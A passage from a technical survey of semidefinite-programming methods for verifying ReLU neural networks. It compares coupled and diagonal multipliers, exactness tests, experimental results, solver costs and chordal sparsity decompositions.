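whose maximum is 0.1, and describe the input set only by 1 − x² ≥ 0. Put weight 1/3.24 on the input x = 1.8 and the remaining weight on x = 0. The average of x² is exactly 1, and both points are true evaluations of the ReLU, but the average output is 0.9/3.24, or about 0.28. No constraint on the neuron can exclude this collection, so even exact copositive multipliers for the neuron leave a bound of at least 0.28.

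Brown and colleagues close this gap by treating the input inequalities like the neurons' sign conditions. The slacks, here 1 − x and 1 + x, join w and s in the non-negative vector, so the matrix also contains their products with the neurons. The product (1 − x)w is negative at x = 1.8 and zero at x = 0, which excludes the collection. In the proof, weight 10 on complementarity and on this product gives

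(w − 0.1) + 10w(x − 0.9 − w) + 10(1 − x)w = −10(w − 0.1)² ≤ 0,

which certifies the exact maximum, 0.1.

The linear equations between layers must also hold at every point. Brown and colleagues impose each equation together with its square. If a quantity has average b and its square has average b², its variance is zero, so it equals b at every point. Substituting w − v for s, as in the earlier sections, has the same effect. Brown and colleagues prove that their completely positive program has the same optimum as the verification problem for every ReLU network whose input set is a bounded polytope. The program is convex but intractable, because it is as hard as copositive programming. Relaxing the completely positive constraint to a doubly non-negative one gives a semidefinite program, whose bound is sound but may be loose.

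### A test that proves a bound exact

Ebihara and colleagues use the dual to check whether a computed bound is exact. Their program (see the section on Lipschitz bounds) bounds ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ for all x within ε of a fixed input x̂, using the product constraints and complementarity.

If the optimal H has rank one, the collection is a single point (x*, w*) that satisfies the three ReLU relations exactly, as in the dual test for feedback loops. The input constraint becomes ‖x* − x̂‖ ≤ ε, so x* is an allowed input. The network's output at x* differs from f(x̂) by exactly the computed bound, which therefore cannot be lowered. The first column of the H returned by the solver contains x*, which is a worst-case input.

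Ebihara and colleagues say that this conclusion cannot be drawn with smaller multiplier classes, naming the doubly hyperdominant class and DeepSDP's. This is correct for doubly hyperdominant multipliers used alone. The function φ(v) = v/2 satisfies all their constraints, so a single point with w = v/2 can be optimal without being a ReLU evaluation. For DeepSDP's class, however, the claim appears to be too strong. The argument needs only w_i ≥ 0, s_i ≥ 0 and complementarity, which DeepSDP and the diagonal program with the ReLU facts both include. Products make the test more likely to succeed because they remove collections of several artificial points, but the test is valid without them.

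The bound can be exact even when the rank is above one. In the running example with x̂ = −1/2 and ε ≥ 1/2, the certified deviation of 1/2 is exact, and the network reaches it at both x = −1 and x = 0. The equal-weight collection of these two evaluations is also optimal, and its matrix has rank two. Whatever the rank, the analyst can extract a candidate input from H and evaluate the network there. If the output deviates by as much as the bound, the bound is exact.

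### The experiments of Ebihara and colleagues

Ebihara and colleagues first applied the test to a random network with three inputs, one hidden layer of six ReLUs and three outputs. For ε = 0.1, the program certified a deviation of at most 0.1088 in 0.053 seconds. H had rank one to numerical accuracy. The extracted input lay at distance 0.1000 from the target, and evaluating the network there gave a deviation of 0.1088, so the bound is exact.

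Their larger network classifies images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs and ten outputs. The multiplier for all 500 neurons would be a matrix of order 1,001, which they considered intractable. They therefore removed every neuron whose sign cannot change near the target image. If r_i is row i of the first weight matrix and v̂_i is the neuron's input at x̂, its input over the ball of radius ε ranges exactly over

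v̂_i − ε‖r_i‖ to v̂_i + ε‖r_i‖.

If the lower end is nonnegative, the neuron is active throughout the ball, and a linear term can replace it. If the upper end is nonpositive, the neuron always outputs zero and can be deleted. The smaller network agrees with the original at every input in the ball. At ε = 0.1, only 26 of the 500 neurons remained undecided, and the order of the multiplier fell to 53.

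The reduced program took 2,289 seconds and returned a bound of 0.1416. H again had rank one, and the extracted image, at distance 0.1000, changed the original network's output by 0.1416. The target image shows a 2, which scored 0.7448 against 0.5347 for the runner-up. The difference between these scores, divided by √2, is about 0.1485. This exceeds the exact maximum deviation of 0.1416, so no perturbation of length up to 0.1 can change the label. The target image has length 9.97, so the guarantee covers perturbations of up to about 1 percent of its length.

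Product multipliers reached the exact value in both experiments, the second of which used a classifier trained for a real task. The experiments do not show how much coupling tightened the bounds, because the paper gives no bound computed with diagonal weights alone. Those weights might have produced the same numbers.

### Coupling switched on and off

Fazlyab and colleagues ran DeepSDP with and without pair terms on random ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer. Each input could vary by 0.1 around 1, and DeepSDP enclosed the set of possible outputs in a hexagon. The pair terms shrank the hexagon, especially for deep networks, though the paper shows this only in plots. The paper also reports that leaving out pairs within a layer did not loosen the bounds, while including pairs across layers was very effective. Most pairs were still redundant, and Fazlyab and colleagues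 left open how to identify the useful ones in advance.

Another of their experiments gives numbers, though only indirect ones. It compares DeepSDP with the earlier semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which has no pair terms. The networks had ten inputs and one output, each input could vary by 0.2, and the bounds are averages over 100 random networks:

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier relaxation | DeepSDP lower by |
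|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 8% |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 12.21 | 9% |
| 4 | not computed | 47.74 | 54.15 | 12% |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 266.3 | 18% |

For two-layer networks, DeepSDP removes a little under a third of the gap between the earlier relaxation's bound and the exact value. Its advantage grows with depth, as expected if pairs of neurons in different layers matter most. Some of the advantage may instead come from the extra freedom DeepSDP allows in the multipliers for neurons whose sign is known.

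The most direct measurement comes from Khalife and colleagues, who tested networks from ACAS Xu, a standard verification benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance. One version of their program described each ReLU separately. The other added the product constraints and complementarity weights of either sign, in blocks of at most ten neurons. Both used the same interval bounds on the neurons. The table gives the width of the certified interval for each of the five outputs, averaged over the networks:

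| Output | Separate neurons | With coupling in blocks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182.2 | 128.2 | 30% |
| 2 | 150.0 | 107.9 | 28% |
| 3 | 156.3 | 110.9 | 29% |
| 4 | 179.5 | 126.4 | 30% |
| 5 | 172.2 | 120.5 | 30% |

The reduction is very even across the outputs, but the average solver time per bound rose from 8.3 to 239 seconds. Coupling may not account for all of the gain, because the blocks impose complementarity as an equality, while the separate description, as written in the paper, contains only the inequality w_i(v_i − w_i) ≥ 0. However, the blocks leave out most pairs of neurons, and Khalife and colleagues report that larger blocks can tighten the bounds further.

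Tighter bounds on individual neurons helped about as much as coupling. Khalife and colleagues computed a polytope of possible outputs for each hidden layer and used it to narrow the intervals of the next. At the sixth hidden layer, these intervals were on average 61.9 percent narrower than those from interval arithmetic. Using them in the coupled program reduced the output widths by another 27 to 30 percent, to 93.1 for the first output. The paper reports no results for the narrower intervals without coupling, so it is unclear how much coupling still contributes once the intervals are tight. Khalife and colleagues left coupling out of the hidden-layer step because the improvement typically did not justify the extra computation.

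α-CROWN, a fast verifier that replaces each ReLU with linear bounds, gave an average width of 373.3 for the first output. The semidefinite program without coupling halves this width, so coupling helps less than switching from linear bounds to quadratic constraints.

### Including every product

Brown and colleagues tested the full doubly non-negative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten ReLUs and one output. They computed each network's exact minimum output by mixed-integer programming. The relaxation was often exact. DeepSDP was sometimes exact, but its median gap was larger by orders of magnitude.

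This seems to conflict with the finding of Fazlyab and colleagues that coupling within a layer does not tighten the bounds, but the two experiments concern different products. The doubly non-negative relaxation contains products that DeepSDP lacks, including products of neurons with input slacks. For φ(x − 0.9), a product with an input slack made the bound exact, although the network has only one neuron and therefore no coupling between neurons.

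Brown and colleagues also tested their relaxation without the constraint that the products be non-negative, keeping the other constraints. The relative errors then ranged from 243 to 51,000, which made the bounds useless. A practical program would lose less, because it would include interval bounds on the neurons, which the test left out. The published relaxations in the comparison include various constraints of that kind and had considerably smaller errors than the stripped-down program.

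Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, repeated the comparison on wider and deeper random networks, again with two inputs. They tested 100 networks of each shape, some with a single hidden layer of varying width and others with several layers of four neurons. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues became looser as the networks grew, while the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is an open question whether the doubly non-negative relaxation is exact as often for larger, trained networks. Their networks were very small, and random weights may not resemble trained ones.

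Their main aim is a faster solver. It writes H as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows linearly with the number of neurons rather than quadratically. The new problem is not convex, so the solver can stop at a local optimum. Depending on the network's shape, it found the optimum of the relaxation in 84 to 100 percent of cases.

The dual searches for the worst collection, so a search that stops early at a local optimum underestimates how bad the output can be and does not give a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a result only if they find multipliers that prove it by satisfying the matrix inequality. Many product constraints hold with equality at the same time, so the multipliers are not unique, and those the solver returns may fail even when others would succeed. Their procedure searches all the admissible multipliers for a set that works. In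 the experiments it never certified a suboptimal result, but in 0.075 percent of cases it timed out on a bound that matched the exact value. The faster solver finds candidate bounds for larger networks, but proving them still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation.

### Where coupling cannot help

If diagonal weights already certify the exact maximum, no sound multiplier can lower the bound. Diagonal weights did this for the single neuron in the first section, where they proved φ(x) ≤ 1 on [−1, 1]. Exact bounds are more likely in shallow networks. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio) cites a 2020 proof by R. Y. Zhang that semidefinite relaxations can be exact for one hidden layer but become loose for several. One hidden layer does not guarantee exactness, since the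 running example has only one and its diagonal bound on [−10, 10] is at least 5.52, while the exact maximum is 1. By the rank-one test, if the diagonal program with the ReLU facts returns a matrix of rank one, its bound is exact and the analyst can skip the coupled program.

Coupling also does not tighten the bound when the sign of every neuron's input is fixed over X. The network is then a linear function plus a constant on X, and the program finds its exact maximum over a ball or a box when given the signs. The pair term between two neurons that are both always active or both always inactive does not tighten the bound either. Either u or w is zero for both neurons, so (w_i − w_j)(u_i − u_j) is identically zero.

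A pair with one decided and one undecided neuron is different. If neuron i is always active, the product w_i w_j ≥ 0 becomes v_i w_j ≥ 0, which multiplies a linear fact about the input by the sign of neuron j. The solver cannot form this product itself. On [−1, 1], the neuron φ(x − 0.9) from above computes the same function as

f(x) = φ(0.1 − φ(1 − x)),

because 1 − x is never negative there. With both neurons in the program, the product w_1w_2 does the work of (1 − x)w, and the bound is the exact 0.1. If the analyst removes the inner neuron because it is always active, the remaining single-neuron program cannot certify less than about 0.28. Ebihara and colleagues note accordingly that neither the reduced nor the original program is always the tighter one. To keep the benefit after removing a decided neuron, the analyst can add the products of its sign condition with the remaining neurons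 by hand, or supply interval bounds, which in this example limit the output to 0.1 directly.

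## The cost in decision variables and solver time

A diagonal multiplier has one weight per neuron, while a coupled multiplier for n neurons can have about 2n² weights in total. The difference hardly matters for a few dozen neurons, but for 500 it determines whether the program fits in memory.

### Counting the unknowns

Symmetric pairwise multipliers have n diagonal weights and one weight for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A doubly hyperdominant matrix need not be symmetric, so all n² of its entries are decision variables. The ReLU products have one weight for each pair of different numbers among the 2n numbers w_i and s_i, or n(2n − 1) weights in total. These include the n complementarity weights. Squares are left out because they cannot improve a bound. Multiplying each w_i and s_i by the constant 1 adds 2n weights, for the conditions w_i ≥ 0 and s_i ≥ 0.

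For the complete set of multipliers, the solver must find a symmetric 2n × 2n matrix M that satisfies one copositivity condition for each sign pattern. M has n(2n + 1) independent entries.

| Multipliers | Formula | n = 10 | n = 26 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | n | 10 | 26 | 500 |
| Symmetric pairwise | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 | 351 | 125,250 |
| Doubly hyperdominant | n² | 100 | 676 | 250,000 |
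| ReLU products | n(2n − 1) | 190 | 1,326 | 499,500 |
| ReLU products with the constant | n(2n + 1) | 210 | 1,378 | 500,500 |
| Complete set, entries of M | n(2n + 1) | 210 | 1,378 | 500,500 |
| Complete set, conditions | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 67,108,864 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Incremental complete set, conditions | 4ⁿ | 1,048,576 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

The usual relaxation adds an auxiliary non-negative matrix to each condition, of order n for the complete set and 2n for the incremental one. Its diagonal can be zero because the semidefinite part can absorb it. For ten neurons, the complete set has 45 auxiliary unknowns per condition, or 46,080 in total. This number is manageable because each unknown appears in only one condition. For 26 neurons there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ unknowns, and storing them takes 174 GB. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore recommend the complete set only for relatively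 small n and subsets of it for larger networks.

The incremental set has about 199 million auxiliary variables for ten neurons. The shorter list of 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions derived in the section on Lipschitz bounds reduces that number to 97,280. The sound pair terms from that section have three variables per pair of neurons, or 374,250 for 500 neurons.

### What an interior-point solver does with these numbers

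The matrix inequality has the form F(y) = F_0 + Σ y_k F_k ⪯ 0, with m unknowns y_k and matrices of order N. For an output bound, N is the number of inputs plus the number of neurons plus one. An interior-point solver starts at a point where F(y) is negative definite and approaches the optimum by Newton steps. A barrier term, −log det(−F(y)), keeps the steps inside the feasible region by growing without limit near its boundary.

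With S = −F(y), each step requires the m × m matrix with entries

tr(S⁻¹F_k S⁻¹F_l),

and then the solution of m linear equations with this matrix. If the F_k are dense, computing the products S⁻¹F_k S⁻¹ takes on the order of mN³ operations and the traces take m²N². Solving the equations takes about m³/3. The matrix itself occupies 8m² bytes in double precision.

The traces are quick to compute because each multiplier term is a product of two linear expressions in z = (1, x, w). If the term is (p·z)(q·z), its matrix is proportional to pqᵀ + qpᵀ. The trace for two such terms can then be computed from four numbers of the form pᵀS⁻¹q, which the solver can compute once for all neurons. A solver that uses this structure spends most of its time solving the linear equations when there are many multipliers. The time per step grows as n³ when m = n, and as n⁶ when m is proportional to n². Doubling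 the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time per step by 8 in the first case and 64 in the second, and the memory by 4 and 16.

For 500 neurons, on a computer that performs 10¹² operations per second, the linear equations alone require:

| Multipliers | Memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 2 MB | under 0.001 s |
| Symmetric pairwise | 125 GB | 11 minutes |
| Doubly hyperdominant | 500 GB | 87 minutes |
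| ReLU products | 2 TB | 11.5 hours |

A solver typically needs a few tens of steps. Ebihara and colleagues judge product multipliers for 500 ReLUs to be intractable, which is consistent with the estimate.

Their reduced program with 26 ReLUs has only about 1,400 weights, so the linear equations take 15 MB and a few milliseconds. Its running time of 2,289 seconds more likely comes from the order of the matrix inequality, which is 811 because all 784 pixels enter it. The change in the image affects the 26 neurons and ten outputs along at most 36 directions. In every other direction, the inequality contains only −τ times a square, which is never positive. Choosing coordinates along these 36 directions therefore reduces the order to at most 63 without changing the bound.

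Memory use and solver time also depend on how the problem is passed to the solver. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, ran DeepSDP with diagonal weights on a network with 12 hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. It sometimes ran out of memory on a machine with 692 GB, although a few weights per neuron should need only tens of megabytes. They were surprised to find that passing the dual problem to the same solver often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster.

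A possible explanation is that the modelling software replaced F(y) with a new matrix variable and added one equation for each of its entries. For a matrix of order 485, this gives about 118,000 equations, which need 111 GB of memory. A matrix of order N gives N(N + 1)/2 equations regardless of the number of weights, so this form is wasteful for diagonal multipliers but can be better for products. With 500 ReLUs and four inputs, it has about 128,000 equations, whereas the other form has 499,500 unknowns. This reduces the memory from 2 TB to about 130 GB, but the time per step still grows as n⁶.

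### Splitting the matrix inequality by layers

Coupling can also destroy sparsity. In a deep network with diagonal weights, most entries of F(y) are zero. The term w_i(v_i − w_i) multiplies the output of neuron i by itself and by the outputs of the preceding layer, so apart from the constant's row and column, nonzero blocks occur only within a layer or between adjacent layers. For three layers, the pattern is

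[A, B, 0; Bᵀ, C, D; 0, Dᵀ, E].

This matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when C can be split into C_1 + C_2 such that

[A, B; Bᵀ, C_1] ⪯ 0 and [C_2, D; Dᵀ, E] ⪯ 0.

One direction holds because the two smaller matrices, each placed in its own rows and columns of the large one, add up to the large matrix. For the other direction, suppose A is negative definite and set C_1 = BᵀA⁻¹B. The first small matrix is then negative semidefinite, and the second is what remains of the large matrix after eliminating the first layer. Elimination changes only the block C and creates no new entry between layers 1 and 3.

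The general theorem uses a graph with one node per row of the matrix and an edge for each entry that may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. If the graph is chordal, the inequality splits exactly into one smaller inequality for each maximal clique, which is a group of mutually connected nodes that is not part of a larger such group.

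Xue and colleagues proved that DeepSDP splits in this way without changing the bound. Their method, Chordal-DeepSDP, allows specifications that multiply inputs by outputs, so each block also includes the last hidden layer. For the network with 12 layers of 40 ReLUs, one matrix of order 485 becomes 11 matrices of order at most 121. A second version uses blocks of order about 81, which cover two adjacent layers and the constant. They conjecture that its bounds, which are sound, are as tight as the first version's. If the specification contains no product of an input and an output, the sparsity pattern splits into these smaller blocks, which then give the same bound.

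The largest test network predicted 30 time steps of a cart balancing a pole and had 120 layers and 4,800 ReLUs. The paper gives running times only in plots. The second version scaled best, but the first was more than three times slower than unsplit DeepSDP in its dual form. Splitting also adds unknowns, because the solver must determine how to divide each shared layer between two blocks. With 40 neurons and the constant, each shared layer adds 861 unknowns. The method therefore helps mainly with deep networks, and it does not split wide layers. COSMO, a solver discussed in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022), combines this decomposition with an algorithm that merges cliques.

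### Which coupling terms preserve the pattern

Coupling neurons within a layer preserves the sparsity pattern. Xue and colleagues prove this for any quadratic constraint on the inputs and outputs of one layer, which covers every within-layer pair term, cycle term and product. They still restrict the pairwise matrix T to be diagonal, citing a counterexample by Pauli and colleagues. But that counterexample concerns differences between two evaluations, and Chordal-DeepSDP uses only one. If all neurons share a slope-restricted activation, within-layer pair terms are sound in Chordal-DeepSDP and need no larger blocks.

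Let neuron i be in one layer and neuron j in the next. The products w_i w_j and w_i s_j preserve the pattern because they involve only the outputs of these two layers. The product w_j s_i breaks it because s_i = w_i − v_i, and v_i depends on the layer before neuron i. A DeepSDP pair term weights w_i s_j and w_j s_i equally, so it always breaks the pattern. With separate product weights, the analyst can omit w_j s_i and keep the other two. For φ(−φ(x)), the product w_1w_2, which preserves the pattern, reduced the bound from R/2 to zero.

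Coupling a pair of neurons in distant layers, say 2 and 10, closes a long cycle in the graph, so every block between those layers must carry information about the earlier neuron. If v_i is a separate coordinate, each of these blocks gains two rows, for v_i and w_i. A few such pairs add little computation, but coupling all neurons in all layers makes the problem one dense matrix again.

Using only pairs within a layer requires fewer decision variables but may not improve the bound. In the network with 12 layers of 40 neurons, only 9,360 of the 114,960 pairs lie within a layer. In the DeepSDP experiments, pairs across layers improved the bound, but within-layer pairs did not.

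### Coupling within a band

In the work on Lipschitz bounds cited in the first section, Xue and colleagues number the neurons layer by layer and allow a pair term only if the two neurons' numbers differ by at most τ, so τ = 0 leaves only diagonal weights. Their method, Chordal-LipSDP, then has blocks of order n_k + n_{k+1} + τ, where n_k is the width of layer k.

The Chordal-LipSDP experiments used random networks of widths 10 to 50 and depths 5 to 50, with τ from 0 to 6 in the timing runs. The running times appear only in plots. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP for depths above 20, but not necessarily for depths up to 10. On the largest network, with 2,450 neurons, a band of τ = 8 needs 22,014 multiplier weights, compared with about 3 million for full coupling. At τ = 8 and above, the test machine, which had 125 GB of memory, sometimes terminated the run.

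The estimates fell by at least an order of magnitude as τ increased, but this is not evidence for coupling. Chordal-LipSDP returns the same value as LipSDP with the same weights, so it shares LipSDP's unsound constraint when τ > 0. In the running example, even τ = 1 produces the false bound of 0. Xue and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote added after publication that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant, and that the claim in the LipSDP paper has since been amended.

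The analysis of the sparsity pattern remains correct and can be used for output bounds, where pair terms are sound. However, a narrow band selects pairs by how the neurons are numbered, which is arbitrary. In a network of width 50, τ = 6 includes only 21 of the 2,500 pairs between two adjacent layers, and including all of them requires τ = 99. An analyst who knows which neurons to couple can renumber each layer to place them close together.

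### Choosing the terms

Khalife and colleagues tested ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. If their blocks of at most ten ReLUs do not overlap, the blocks contain at most 5,700 of the 179,700 possible product weights, or about 3 percent. Even so, the program with these blocks took about 29 times as long to solve.

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, build on an existing relaxation with one matrix for every two consecutive layers. The relaxation includes products of linear inequalities, such as a neuron's bounds, and uses a heuristic to select a percentage of them. They observe that having more classes leaves time for fewer products, because a conventional verifier solves a separate program for every wrong class. An image from a data set with 1,000 classes needs 999 programs. Including fewer products saves time but loosens the bounds. Boyer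 and colleagues instead introduce variables that indicate the most dangerous wrong class, and verify all classes in one program.

The dual solution offers a more systematic way to select products. The analyst first solves the diagonal program and obtains its table of averages H. Computing the average of every product from H takes far less time than solving the coupled program. The current collection of points violates any product with a negative average, so the analyst adds the worst of these and solves again. For φ(−φ(x)), the analyst can already identify w_1w_2 as the missing term from the first table.

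Every round gives a sound bound, so the analyst can stop at any time. If no product has a negative average, H satisfies all the constraints of the full program, so the current bound equals the full program's bound. The number of rounds is not known in advance, and the solver may need many products, but it never has to handle those whose averages stay non-negative.

The same approach works for doubly hyperdominant multipliers, although their inequalities correspond to (n + 1)! permutations. The most violated inequality is the one whose permutation π maximizes the sum of the averages of w_i u_π(i), with the imaginary neuron included. Finding π is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in about n³ operations. For the three invented points in the section on these multipliers, the identity gives a total of 3 and the cycle gives 6, so the method finds the missing cycle inequality.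 Each round adds one weight instead of n².

### Other solvers

Coupling can cause numerical difficulties even in small programs. Interior-point methods rely on strictly feasible points, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* addresses relaxations that lack them. A product constraint can eliminate these points. For the network φ(−φ(x)), the product constraint and complementarity together force the average of w_2² to be zero, so every feasible H has a zero row and none is positive definite. The multiplier bound 1/(4λ) approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. Deleting the second neuron, whose output is always zero, removes the difficulty in this case.

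First-order solvers avoid the m × m matrix. A typical step computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix of order N, which takes about N³ operations, and evaluates each multiplier term once. Coupling weights are additional non-negative unknowns, and for 500 neurons they take a few megabytes. First-order solvers need many more steps and return a less accurate solution, but that solution can still give a sound bound. Suppose that all weights have the correct sign but the matrix inequality holds only up to δ, so that its left side is at most δ(1 + ‖x‖² + ‖w‖²). If interval bounds give 1 + ‖x‖² + ‖w‖² ≤ B on the input set, then d + δB is a valid bound. With B = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the correction δB is 0.001.

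The low-rank solver of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, accepts all the ReLU products. For 500 ReLUs and a few inputs, its two-column matrix has only about 1,000 unknowns, but the proof still needs a multiplier for each of the 499,500 product constraints.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) instead builds on bound propagation, which passes linear bounds from layer to layer, and is designed to approach the tightness of semidefinite programming. It captures some dependence between neurons with one extra parameter per layer, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of neuron pairs. However, the analyst cannot choose individual coupling weights.
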